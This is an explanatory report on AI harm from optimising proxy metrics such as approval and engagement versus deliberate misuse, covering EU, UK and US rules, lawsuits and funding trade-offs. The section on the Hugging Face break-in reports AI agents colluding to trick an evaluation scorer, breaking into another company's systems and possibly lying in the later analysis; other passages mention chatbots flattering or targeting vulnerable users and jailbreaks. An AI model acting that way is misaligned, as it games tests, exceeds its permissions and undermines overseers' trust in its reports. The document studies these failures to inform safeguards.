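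Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to test a model as people are expected to use it and to match the skill of people trying to misuse it. But they suggest that 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. In that time, evaluators could count how many bad investment plans a chatbot endorses, but they couldn't learn whether its users regret following its advice.

Monitoring after release, which the Code also requires, would have to detect harm that appears later. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the Code discussed how information about models' real-world behaviour could support this monitoring. If developers have to collect such information, they may find metric-driven harm even though no compulsory heading names it.

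### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The compulsory list once included a harm that needed no malicious user. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by independent experts, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of five compulsory risks. It defined this as a risk from a model's own tendencies and expressly excluded intentional misuse. Its example was the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, where a fault like the one in the health-care score could affect many people.

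| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Five | Four | Four |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | An example to consider |
| Public mental health | Not named | Not named | An example to consider |
| Manipulation | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference | Distorting people's decisions, whatever the company intended | Strategic distortion aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |

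The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two reasons for shortening the list. The drafters wanted to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought some of the removed risks, though serious, were better addressed by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, including those on data protection and online platforms.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, disputes both reasons. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities. The critique also argues that the AI Act does not require a risk to be so closely linked to capabilities, because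 the Act treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well.

CDT's reply about other laws is stronger because it identifies particular gaps. Suppose a recruitment company builds a screening tool on a model that gives lower marks to job applicants who write in a certain dialect. The tool may count as high-risk under the AI Act, in which case the company would have duties to manage bias. But redesigning the tool may not remove a fault in the model, and the third draft did not require the model's developer to tell the company what it had done to detect bias. If another company used the same model in a product that the Act did not class as high-risk, the duties to manage bias would not apply.

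The drafters explained in the second draft that they had preferred risks that international bodies already recognised, that a developer could assess, and that some developers or researchers had shown how to test. Discrimination had met these criteria, so a lack of tests does not explain why the drafters removed it. Sycophancy would have been harder to include under the same criteria, since OpenAI had no pre-release test for it until after the third draft appeared. A rule that selects harms partly by whether tests already exist gives companies little reason to develop the missing tests.

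The drafters knew that bad metrics could weaken the Code itself. The second draft proposed performance indicators, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written procedures, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target with useless procedures. The European Commission's third draft dropped the indicators. Its principles include avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics and distinguishing, where it matters, between intentional and unintentional risks.

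Critics of the list had different reasons for wanting discrimination back. Hugging Face had objected to the choice of compulsory risks since the first draft. Its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, repeated the objection and favoured letting developers concentrate on more immediate concerns. The final Code moves slightly towards the critics. Developers "will draw upon" non-discrimination and the other examples when they compile their lists, whereas the third draft offered them for "potential consideration". But a risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which was CDT's main complaint.

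### Whether "harmful manipulation" covers flattery

Of the compulsory risks, harmful manipulation is the most likely to cover a model that flatters people because they reward flattery. Whether it does depends on the wording, which changed between drafts.

The third draft defined manipulation as the targeted distortion of a person's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation, that leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken and is likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. It included a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its ability. As a guide, it referred to manipulative or deceptive techniques that a system might use "irrespective of the intention" of the company behind it.

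The restaurant chatbot might well have met this definition if enough users had lost money. The woman's own case would still be open to dispute, because she might have invested anyway. The company could also argue that a general tendency to agree with people does not "target" anyone.

The final wording makes the company's argument stronger. Samwald and colleagues describe a risk from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make important decisions. "Enabling" and "strategic" suggest that the model is helping someone carry out a plan. The final wording also drops the phrase about intention. A government that used a chatbot to spread propaganda would fit the definition easily, but a company that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would not.

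Some of the text supports the opposite reading. The final definition gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and people often do not notice flattery. Samwald and colleagues also ask developers to interpret the Code by its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk as the Act defines it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, manipulative chatbots learned to pick out the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement. This comes close to "personalised targeting", even though no person had planned it.

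The compulsory list therefore probably excludes ordinary flattery, but it may cover a model that learns to single out vulnerable people. A developer that wanted to avoid testing for either could reasonably argue for the narrow reading.

Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company can therefore break this rule without intending harm. But the system must still use one of these techniques, and a chatbot that is merely too agreeable may not.

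### A European law that reaches engagement

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals with metric-driven harm much more directly. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, a company that runs one must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. The DSA has its own meaning for the term, which covers:

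- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to children, and to people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must examine how its recommendation system and other design choices contribute to these risks, and how people might deliberately manipulate the service. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing what the recommendation system optimises. Neither article depends on what the company intended, so a single assessment can cover both misuse and metric-driven harm.

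In July 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had broken these rules through the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission was concerned about endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of these features and had ignored available information about how long children used the apps at night.

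The Commission's reasoning resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves. The Commission said that such features keep people scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode", according to *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026). In the model's terms, a video that starts by itself raises moreishness, because the user must make an effort to stop but not to continue.

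The Commission also judged Meta's existing protections inadequate. Teenagers can easily dismiss the time reminders, and the parental controls work only if parents have the time and skill to learn them. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce effective breaks and make recommendations less focused on engagement. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, a fine that Duffy says could exceed $12 billion.

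Meta disputes the findings. It points to its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. Other evidence suggests that having such tools is not enough. Duffy describes a report in which researchers at New York University and Northeastern University judged that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either did not work or were too hard for them to find.

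Under this duty, the Commission can act if Meta failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly or to take reasonable steps against it. The Commission does not have to calculate how much long-term harm engagement ranking does, which nobody has established. A confirmed finding would therefore be weak evidence of how many people Instagram has harmed.

Asking for recommendations that are "less focused on engagement" also doesn't specify what they should focus on instead. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what people said they wanted made feeds calmer but left attacks on readers' political opponents about as common as before. A regulator could therefore remove one bad metric and get another in its place.

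Enforcement of the DSA is also slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach preliminary findings. In addition, the DSA's strictest duties do not apply to many AI products. CDT notes that they cover a model's developer only if the developer also runs a very large platform or search engine that relies on the model. A companion app with five million users would be exempt, even if its owner aggressively pursued hours of use.

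Putting both kinds of harm in one assessment does not guarantee that a company will give them equal attention. According to an initial analysis cited by CDT, platforms' first risk reports under the DSA dealt mainly with risks created by users and too little with risks from the platforms' own design. AI companies' public reporting also tends to focus on risks created by users.

### The British institute's change of name

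Britain's main public body for testing advanced AI works by agreement with companies and does not impose legal duties on them. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with plans to test for effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

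Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and maintained that other bodies handle bias. In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces rules on the fair use of personal data. Leaving bias to them avoids duplication, and a small technical institute can't examine everything.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of the UK's AI Security Institute. He warned that this could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

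His concern is reasonable because the bodies do different jobs. A regulator usually deals with an organisation that has used a system unfairly, while the institute can examine a leading model before its release. If nobody looks for bias at that stage, regulators may later find the same fault in many products. Kyle's answer also covers only bias. He does not say who should test whether a chatbot trained on approval gives people bad advice.

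In practice, the institute has continued to study some of these effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. These figures show how many people could be exposed to emotional dependence, but not how many are dependent or worse off.

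In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers at the institute and several universities also had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to AI models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers were measuring what happens when a developer optimises for changing people's minds, a metric that leaves out truth, among other things.

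This work counts against the strongest claim about the new name, that it ended the institute's interest in everything except attackers. The study of persuasion has an obvious security use, however, because a hostile government could run such a model. Emotional dependence is a better test of how wide the remit still is, because it can do harm without an attacker. The institute's stated purpose does not include metric-driven harm, which could matter when ministers next decide what to cut.

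### Catastrophes and companions in American states

In the United States, two of the largest states have passed laws on the most capable models that leave little room for metric-driven harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

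- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical chatbot in the earlier example fatally harms 1,000 of its 500 million users each year, one at a time, by agreeing with them when it should not. This would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because no single incident kills more than 50 people and agreeing with someone is not on the law's list. An attack with the same expected number of deaths would count as one.

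New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered cases in which weapons, or a model's largely unsupervised criminal conduct, killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

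California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which defines them broadly as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The table compares SB 243 with the laws on catastrophe.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers the duty | Mass casualties or enormous damage | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content shown to children, and users mistaking a chatbot for a person |
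| Who bears it | Developers of the most capable models | Companies that offer companion chatbots |
| Main requirements | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Tell users that they are talking to AI, follow a protocol for conversations about suicide, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
| Enforcement | State authorities can seek civil penalties | Injured users can sue |

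SB 243 addresses harm that can come from ordinary use of a product, and a company can break it without intending harm. But it regulates what the chatbot does at certain moments, not what the company trains it to achieve. A company that displays every required notice could still comply while training its chatbot to maximise hours of use.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging greater engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement, the part of the bill most directly aimed at a proxy metric, before the final vote.

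A practical argument for the weaker version is that a company can easily check whether it shows a reminder every three hours, while it is hard to say when an enjoyable conversation becomes an attempt to increase engagement. But reminders may do little. The European Commission has criticised Meta's time reminders because teenagers can dismiss them, and a lonely person could just as easily dismiss a chatbot's.

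SB 243 would also not protect the woman with the restaurant plan. The chatbot might not count as a companion chatbot, and even if it did, the law has no rule against flattering people into financial decisions.

### American courts and engagement

People injured by engagement-driven design can still sue where no statute covers it. Their main obstacle has been Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online companies from liability as publishers of what other people post. Courts must decide whether a claim about a recommendation algorithm concerns publishing or product design.

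In 2023, two courts differed on which claims could proceed in large groups of cases against Meta and other social media companies. A federal judge in California allowed claims about faulty parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account, but held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims about endless feeds, the timing of notifications and algorithms that promote addictive use. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected the product-defect claims but allowed a negligence claim. In her view, the plaintiffs alleged that the features were harmful regardless of what other users had posted.

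The federal ruling allowed people to sue over missing safeguards but protected the choice of metric. The state ruling made it much more likely that a jury would consider the metric.

Duffy reports that two American juries found in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases that focused on many of the features the European Commission criticised. These verdicts show that a jury can hold a company responsible for how it pursued engagement. They do not settle the scientific dispute about social media's average effect on young people, because a jury decides whether a particular defendant is liable on the evidence presented.

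The finding of intention also makes the two kinds of harm harder to separate. A company that optimises for time spent usually doesn't intend the damage, but its internal records may show that it knew about the damage and carried on. That gives companies a further reason not to study the effects of their metrics. The DSA works better in this respect because failing to study those effects is itself a breach.

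Chatbot makers may be easier to sue than companies that run feeds, because they can't so easily say that somebody else wrote the words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character.AI go ahead, which a mother had brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's death.

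Lawsuits can compensate people no regulator protects, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to test their products. But a court usually acts after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to prove what caused the injury. The woman who lost her savings would have to show that the chatbot's maker owed her a duty of care, and that she would have kept the money if the chatbot's answer had been more candid.

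## Whether to keep two categories, and how to split effort between them

A court hearing the woman's claim about her savings would ask what the chatbot's maker intended and what it could have done differently. The same two questions are a test of whether misuse and metric-driven harm should stay separate categories. The division works well if intended harm calls for one set of remedies and unintended harm for another. It works for the grandparent scam, where the remedy is to stop a fraudster, and for the restaurant advice, where the remedy is a better reward signal, but other cases are harder.

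### A propagandist who exploits a ranking

Suppose a propagandist opens a thousand fake accounts that post false stories about a minority and reply angrily to one another. The platform treats replies as a sign of interest, so it shows the stories to millions of people. This is misuse because the propagandist intends harm, even though the platform's operators don't.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded incidents, describes cases of this kind. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched queries to the words beside an image, and because no such product exists, the ovens appeared at the top of the results for that phrase. TikTok's system could automatically remove a post if enough users reported it, so trolls reported posts by creators from minority groups. These creators' penalties grew with the number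 of reports, even when reviewers found that a video had broken no rule.

Both groups of attackers exploited a proxy. Google used nearby words as a proxy for relevance, and TikTok used reports as a proxy for rule-breaking. Closing the attackers' accounts would have stopped one campaign. TikTok could also have given less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports had been wrong, which would have protected creators from later campaigns and from ordinary users who report whatever they dislike.

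The propagandist's platform has a similar choice. If it gave replies less weight when ranking posts, his stories would reach fewer people, and so would angry posts from sincere users. His intent makes this misuse, but correcting the metric may do more good than banning him. He might learn to exploit the new ranking too, so the platform would still need people to look for fake accounts.

### A company that knows about the harm

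Starbucks introduced software that assigned shifts based on predicted customer numbers. The software prioritised savings, and workers often got their schedules at short notice, while their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann classes this harm as unintentional because Starbucks overlooked its workers' needs but probably did not set out to cause them hardship.

Suppose another chain uses similar software, surveys its staff, and learns that a third of them can no longer arrange childcare. The managers don't want anyone to suffer, but they keep the software despite the survey because it saves $2 million a year.

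The metric and the schedules have not changed since the survey, but the remedy is different. While the managers didn't know about the harm, an assessment of the software's effects might have prevented it. They would learn nothing new from another assessment now, so somebody has to make the harm expensive. If a regulator had a 10% chance of catching the chain and fining it $10 million, the expected fine would be $1 million and the software would still pay for itself. At a 30% chance, the expected fine would be $3 million, and the managers would do better to change the schedules.

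Hoffmann accepts that intention is a matter of degree. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's decisions to judge its intentions, so Hoffmann assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is reasonable for a study that relies on press reports, but it may make companies that keep their surveys secret look more innocent than they are.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

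In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, and an automated scorer judged their answers. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

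Many of the messages were about tricking the scorer into accepting false solutions. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations in lead-up to Hugging Face attack* quotes METR's judgement that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for, but in both they were trying to do better on the test.

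METR's conclusion about the motive is uncertain. Its three-person team had too much material to read by hand in the time available, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the team did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have detected any lies.

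The break-in caused the kind of damage that misuse does, but no malicious user was involved. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and did not want them to attack another company. The case also stretches the definition of metric-driven harm, because the damage came from trying to raise a score, whether or not the score rose. It would probably count as misalignment under Google DeepMind's scheme.

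OpenAI says the models under test did not have the cyber safeguards or automatic review that it uses in its products. Those safeguards are largely meant to stop malicious users, but they might also have stopped these agents. However, a hacking test doesn't work on a model that refuses to hack, so better isolation would have been a more practical defence.

A better test might have helped too. If 10 problems out of 100 are impossible, an honest agent can score at most 90, while one that fools the scorer can score 100. The testers could remove the impossible problems, or treat any "solution" to one of them as evidence of cheating. A team responsible only for misuse might have improved only the isolation, and a team responsible only for metrics might have improved only the scoring.

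### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

Some writers think that sorting harms by intent does more damage than good. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) discusses existential risk, or "x-risk", which includes human extinction. He objects that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted a disaster. In the discussion under his post, he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He expects most of the danger to come from people who don't want a disaster but accept an obvious risk because they stand to gain from it.

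The chain that kept its scheduling software is an example. If accident and misuse are the only categories, such companies will prefer to call the harm an accident.

Krueger prefers to call many of these risks structural. Rohin Shah replied that this word can also hide blame. He argued that "accident", when used about a product, often implies that somebody should have dealt with the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds more as though no particular person or organisation was at fault.

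Krueger called this a good point but worried that if people blame developers, they will think developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful. Both men describe a real danger. An inquiry into the Uber crash that considered only the engineers who switched off the brake would have missed the pressure on them. A chatbot's maker could also blame competition for flattery that it could have reduced at little cost.

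Other participants defended the distinction between intended and unintended disasters. Steven Byrnes said that newcomers often assume an AI catastrophe must be intentional, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise, so he needs words for the difference. He also disputed that "accident" excuses anyone. The official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had that word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

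One participant suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude the warning was not about them. He thought it was better to focus on the AI system's properties than on its developers' state of mind.

Bensinger's point supports keeping metric-driven harm as a category, because the term describes how the harm arises. An auditor can check whether users do worse as a chatbot's ratings rise, even without knowing what the company that made it was thinking. A court or regulator that wants to punish the company would still have to ask what the company knew.

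One of the people who wrote the 2022 post that clarified structural risk later came to doubt that sorting risks helps at all. He wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or bad incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. Each harm could be labelled by the cause that contributed most, but it is unclear what "most" would mean. In the propagandist's case, neither his malice nor the platform's ranking would have done much harm alone, so there is no sensible way to say which caused more harm.

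### Sorting harms by remedy

Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by grouping risks that have similar remedies. Hoffmann also uses categories to choose remedies, but divides harms more finely, into six mechanisms. Only the first three in the table are intentional.

| Mechanism | Example | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Bans on unacceptable uses |
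| Misuse | State-sponsored hackers use ChatGPT to help deceive their targets | Limits on what a model will produce and who can use it |
| Attacks on AI systems | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions | Backup checks, so that important decisions don't rest on one input |
| AI failures | Software in Arkansas miscalculates how much home care disabled people need | Better testing, and appeals to a human |
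| Failures of human oversight | Software flags 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and staff reject more than half of those tests | Interfaces suited to human limitations, and reviews of many decisions together |
| Integration harm | A gunfire detector sends Chicago police on about 70 calls a day, which slows their response to emergencies | An assessment before deployment that consults the people it will affect |

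Hoffmann concludes that no single approach will work for all six. Security measures can reduce misuse but won't make a shift schedule fairer, and accurate software won't help if its operators ignore warning signs. This is a good argument against having one team handle all unintentional harm with one method.

Hoffmann has no separate category for metric-driven harm. Much of it would be integration harm, which Hoffmann defines as harm from a system that works as intended in an unsuitable setting. For example, Amazon's search and recommendation software was supposed to promote popular and relevant products but ended up promoting books with false claims about vaccines. But Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, so the health-care score would probably fall into that category instead. Hoffmann's categories would therefore separate harms that share a cause, although a biased score and a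 misleading search page may well need different remedies.

To check the categories, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, and most incidents were unintentional. This is a reason not to devote all effort to malicious users, but it is little evidence about harms from optimising metrics, because many AI failures are simple errors. In another 48 incidents, somebody clearly meant harm, but Hoffmann, as an outsider, could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built a harmful one.

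Like people who want to start with misuse, Hoffmann thinks harm is easier to target when a motivated person causes it. Unintentional harm more often needs several remedies and the cooperation of more people.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. Their definition would include work on flattery, feeds and health-care scores. Research on some other moral questions, such as whether a company that controls what millions of people read has legitimate power over them, would count only if it aimed to reduce harm.

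They give two reasons. The first is that severe and ordinary harms often have the same origin. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained such material. The second is that boundaries affect which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. A field that considers only catastrophes will rank a project on everyday harm low, even when that project would prevent more harm for the same money.

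One worry is that work on catastrophes would then lose support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not.

Their argument is persuasive if funders can judge how much harm a project will prevent. Funders often can't, and may then favour whatever is easiest to measure. A test of jailbreaks produces a percentage within a week, while a study of advice that people later regret takes months and may be inconclusive. A funder that ranked both projects by quick results would be using a faulty proxy for harm prevented. Reserving some money for slower work could protect against this, even within a single field.

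### What the next unit of money would achieve

A funder choosing between two problems needs to know the marginal return on each, meaning how much more harm the next unit of spending would prevent. Arguments about priorities often compare the problems' total importance instead. The first units of spending on a problem usually achieve the most because they fund the most promising work.

A simple model makes the difference clear. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that:

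harm averted = k × ln(spending)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of spending averts the same additional amount of harm. The number k is higher when the problem is larger or easier to reduce. The return on the next unit of spending is about k divided by current spending.

Let k be 3 for misuse and 1 for metric-driven harm, and let current spending be 90 and 10. Then:

next unit on misuse: 3 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.033

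next unit on metrics: 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1

With 90 units spent on misuse and 10 on metrics, the next unit averts three times as much harm if it goes to metrics, even though k is three times as high for misuse. As money moves from misuse to metrics, the return on metrics falls and the return on misuse rises. The best split of 100 units is 75 on misuse and 25 on metrics, where both returns are 0.04. Compared with the 90/10 split, this averts about 0.92 more harm from optimising metrics and 0.55 less from misuse, a net gain of 0.37.

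The answer depends heavily on k. The next table keeps k at 3 for misuse and current spending at 90 and 10.

| k for metrics | Return on next unit, misuse | Return on next unit, metrics | Best split, misuse to metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.3 | 50 to 50 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 75 to 25 |
| one third | 0.033 | 0.033 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 91 to 9 |

If work on metrics is so intractable that its k is only 0.3, the next unit of effort should go to misuse. Even then, the current split would be almost right.

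The model combines the arguments about neglect, tractability and urgency. Neglect affects current spending, while tractability and the size of the harm affect k. Evidence that metric-driven harm gets little money isn't enough to show that it should get more, because its k might be tiny. Misuse could also be worse without warranting the next unit of spending, because so much may already go to it. With these spending figures, work on metric-driven harm should get more money if its k is more than a ninth of the k for misuse, but nobody has measured either k.

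### What the model leaves out

The 10 units may be an undercount, because they leave out research that addresses the same problems but isn't called AI safety. If that research already receives another 30 units, the return on the next unit spent on metrics falls to 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025, and that unit should go to misuse even if k is 1 for metrics.

Some work also reduces both kinds of harm. Better scoring of AI agents, for example, could make tests of hacking safer and help developers notice when a chatbot is flattering people for ratings. Suppose each unit of effort spent on metrics reduces misuse as much as a fifth of a unit spent on misuse directly. With k at 0.3, the next unit spent on metrics would then avert about 0.037 in total, compared with 0.033 for the next unit spent on misuse.

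If a funder doesn't know k for metrics but thinks 0.3 and 1 are equally likely, it can use the average, 0.65, which makes the best split about 82 to 18. It could also pay for a small study first and move the money once it knows more. The study would improve later decisions, in addition to any harm it prevented directly.

The smooth curve can be misleading at low levels of spending. On this curve, the first few units are very productive whatever the problem, so the best split always includes some spending on each problem, even if the work turns out to be hopeless. Real projects may also need a minimum amount. If a useful year-long study of chatbot users costs 15 units, a budget of 10 may produce only several studies that are too short.

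The model also puts all harm on one scale and uses only averages. Anyone who thinks a sudden catastrophe deserves extra weight should use a higher k for misuse, and raise it again if AI models become much better at designing weapons. Adding lost savings to political hostility requires a value judgement that the formula can't supply.

Finally, companies, governments and charities each control only part of the 100 units, so a funder should consider what the others already do. If total spending is 90 on misuse and 10 on metrics, and a charity has 5 more units, it should put all 5 into metrics when k is 1. Copying the best overall split would send most of its money to misuse, where it does less good. Some of the most useful corrections also don't come out of a research budget. A platform that gives angry replies less weight may lose revenue, but it doesn't have to take a researcher off weapons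 work.

### A separate programme

A laboratory or government could give metric-driven harm its own programme, with its own staff, money and tests. The programme could hire people who understand reward signals alongside people who know how to study users, two groups that now rarely work together. It would also protect long studies from losing their staff when a manager wanted everyone to work on the latest hacking incident.

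Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences. Separate teams may fail to learn from each other, and a company can ignore the less powerful one.

Hard cases like the propagandist add to this worry, because his case would concern both the misuse team and the metrics team, and each might leave it to the other. A joint review could deal with such cases, but it would make the programme less separate. A fixed budget could also continue after the reasons for it had gone. If the first few studies showed that little could be done, the money should be spent elsewhere, but the programme's staff might be the least likely to recommend that.

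### One process for every cause

A company could instead investigate every serious incident in the same way, whoever or whatever caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes aviation, health care and industry as its models. Organisations in those fields collect reports of accidents and near misses, which investigators use to find root causes and look for patterns.

METR wants AI companies to do something similar. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, asking what drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

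The advantage is that investigators don't have to choose a category before they know what happened. An inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in could recommend better isolation and a better scorer in the same report. If an inquiry into a chatbot found that managers had known about the harm, it could refer the matter to a regulator.

This option has a serious gap, because slow harm may never produce an incident. Hoffmann, who favours mandatory incident reporting, left out the effects of AI companions on human relationships because they rarely appear as separate events. A company could close part of the gap by treating certain measurements as incidents. For instance, if a holdout group ended up three points more satisfied than other users, the company would have to investigate as it would after a break-in.

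Investigations are also expensive. According to SC Magazine UK, the researchers investigating the break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI model access provided by OpenAI. No company could spend that much on every complaint, so someone would have to choose which cases mattered most. Dramatic attacks could easily take up most of the investigators' time.

### Leaving metrics to sector regulators

The third option is to let AI safety bodies concentrate on misuse and leave harms from metrics to the regulators of medicine, finance, employment and the media. Hoffmann's study gives this some support. Many of its examples involve simple, single-purpose systems, and Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on a system's capability. A health regulator can judge better than an expert on advanced AI whether a score picks out the sickest patients.

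Organisations in the right sector may still not check their software for errors. In Arkansas, neither the agency that used the home-care software nor the company that supplied it found the errors, despite repeated complaints, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. The software had miscalculated the needs of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

Rules within a sector can even make a metric more harmful. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe certain drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medicine they need.

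This option is a poor fit for general-purpose chatbots, because the same model may discuss investments, rashes and divorces. If one reward signal makes it flatter people on all three subjects, a financial regulator and a health regulator would each see part of the problem, and probably neither could make the developer retrain the model. Existing laws leave further gaps, since the European duties that most directly address engagement apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

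Sector regulators are a better choice for software with one job and a measurable outcome, such as a health-care score or a shift schedule. For general models, the developer is better placed to act, and a single incident process would suit cases that involve both an attacker and a bad metric. That process would still need tests for flattery and money set aside for long studies, but neither requires a separate department.
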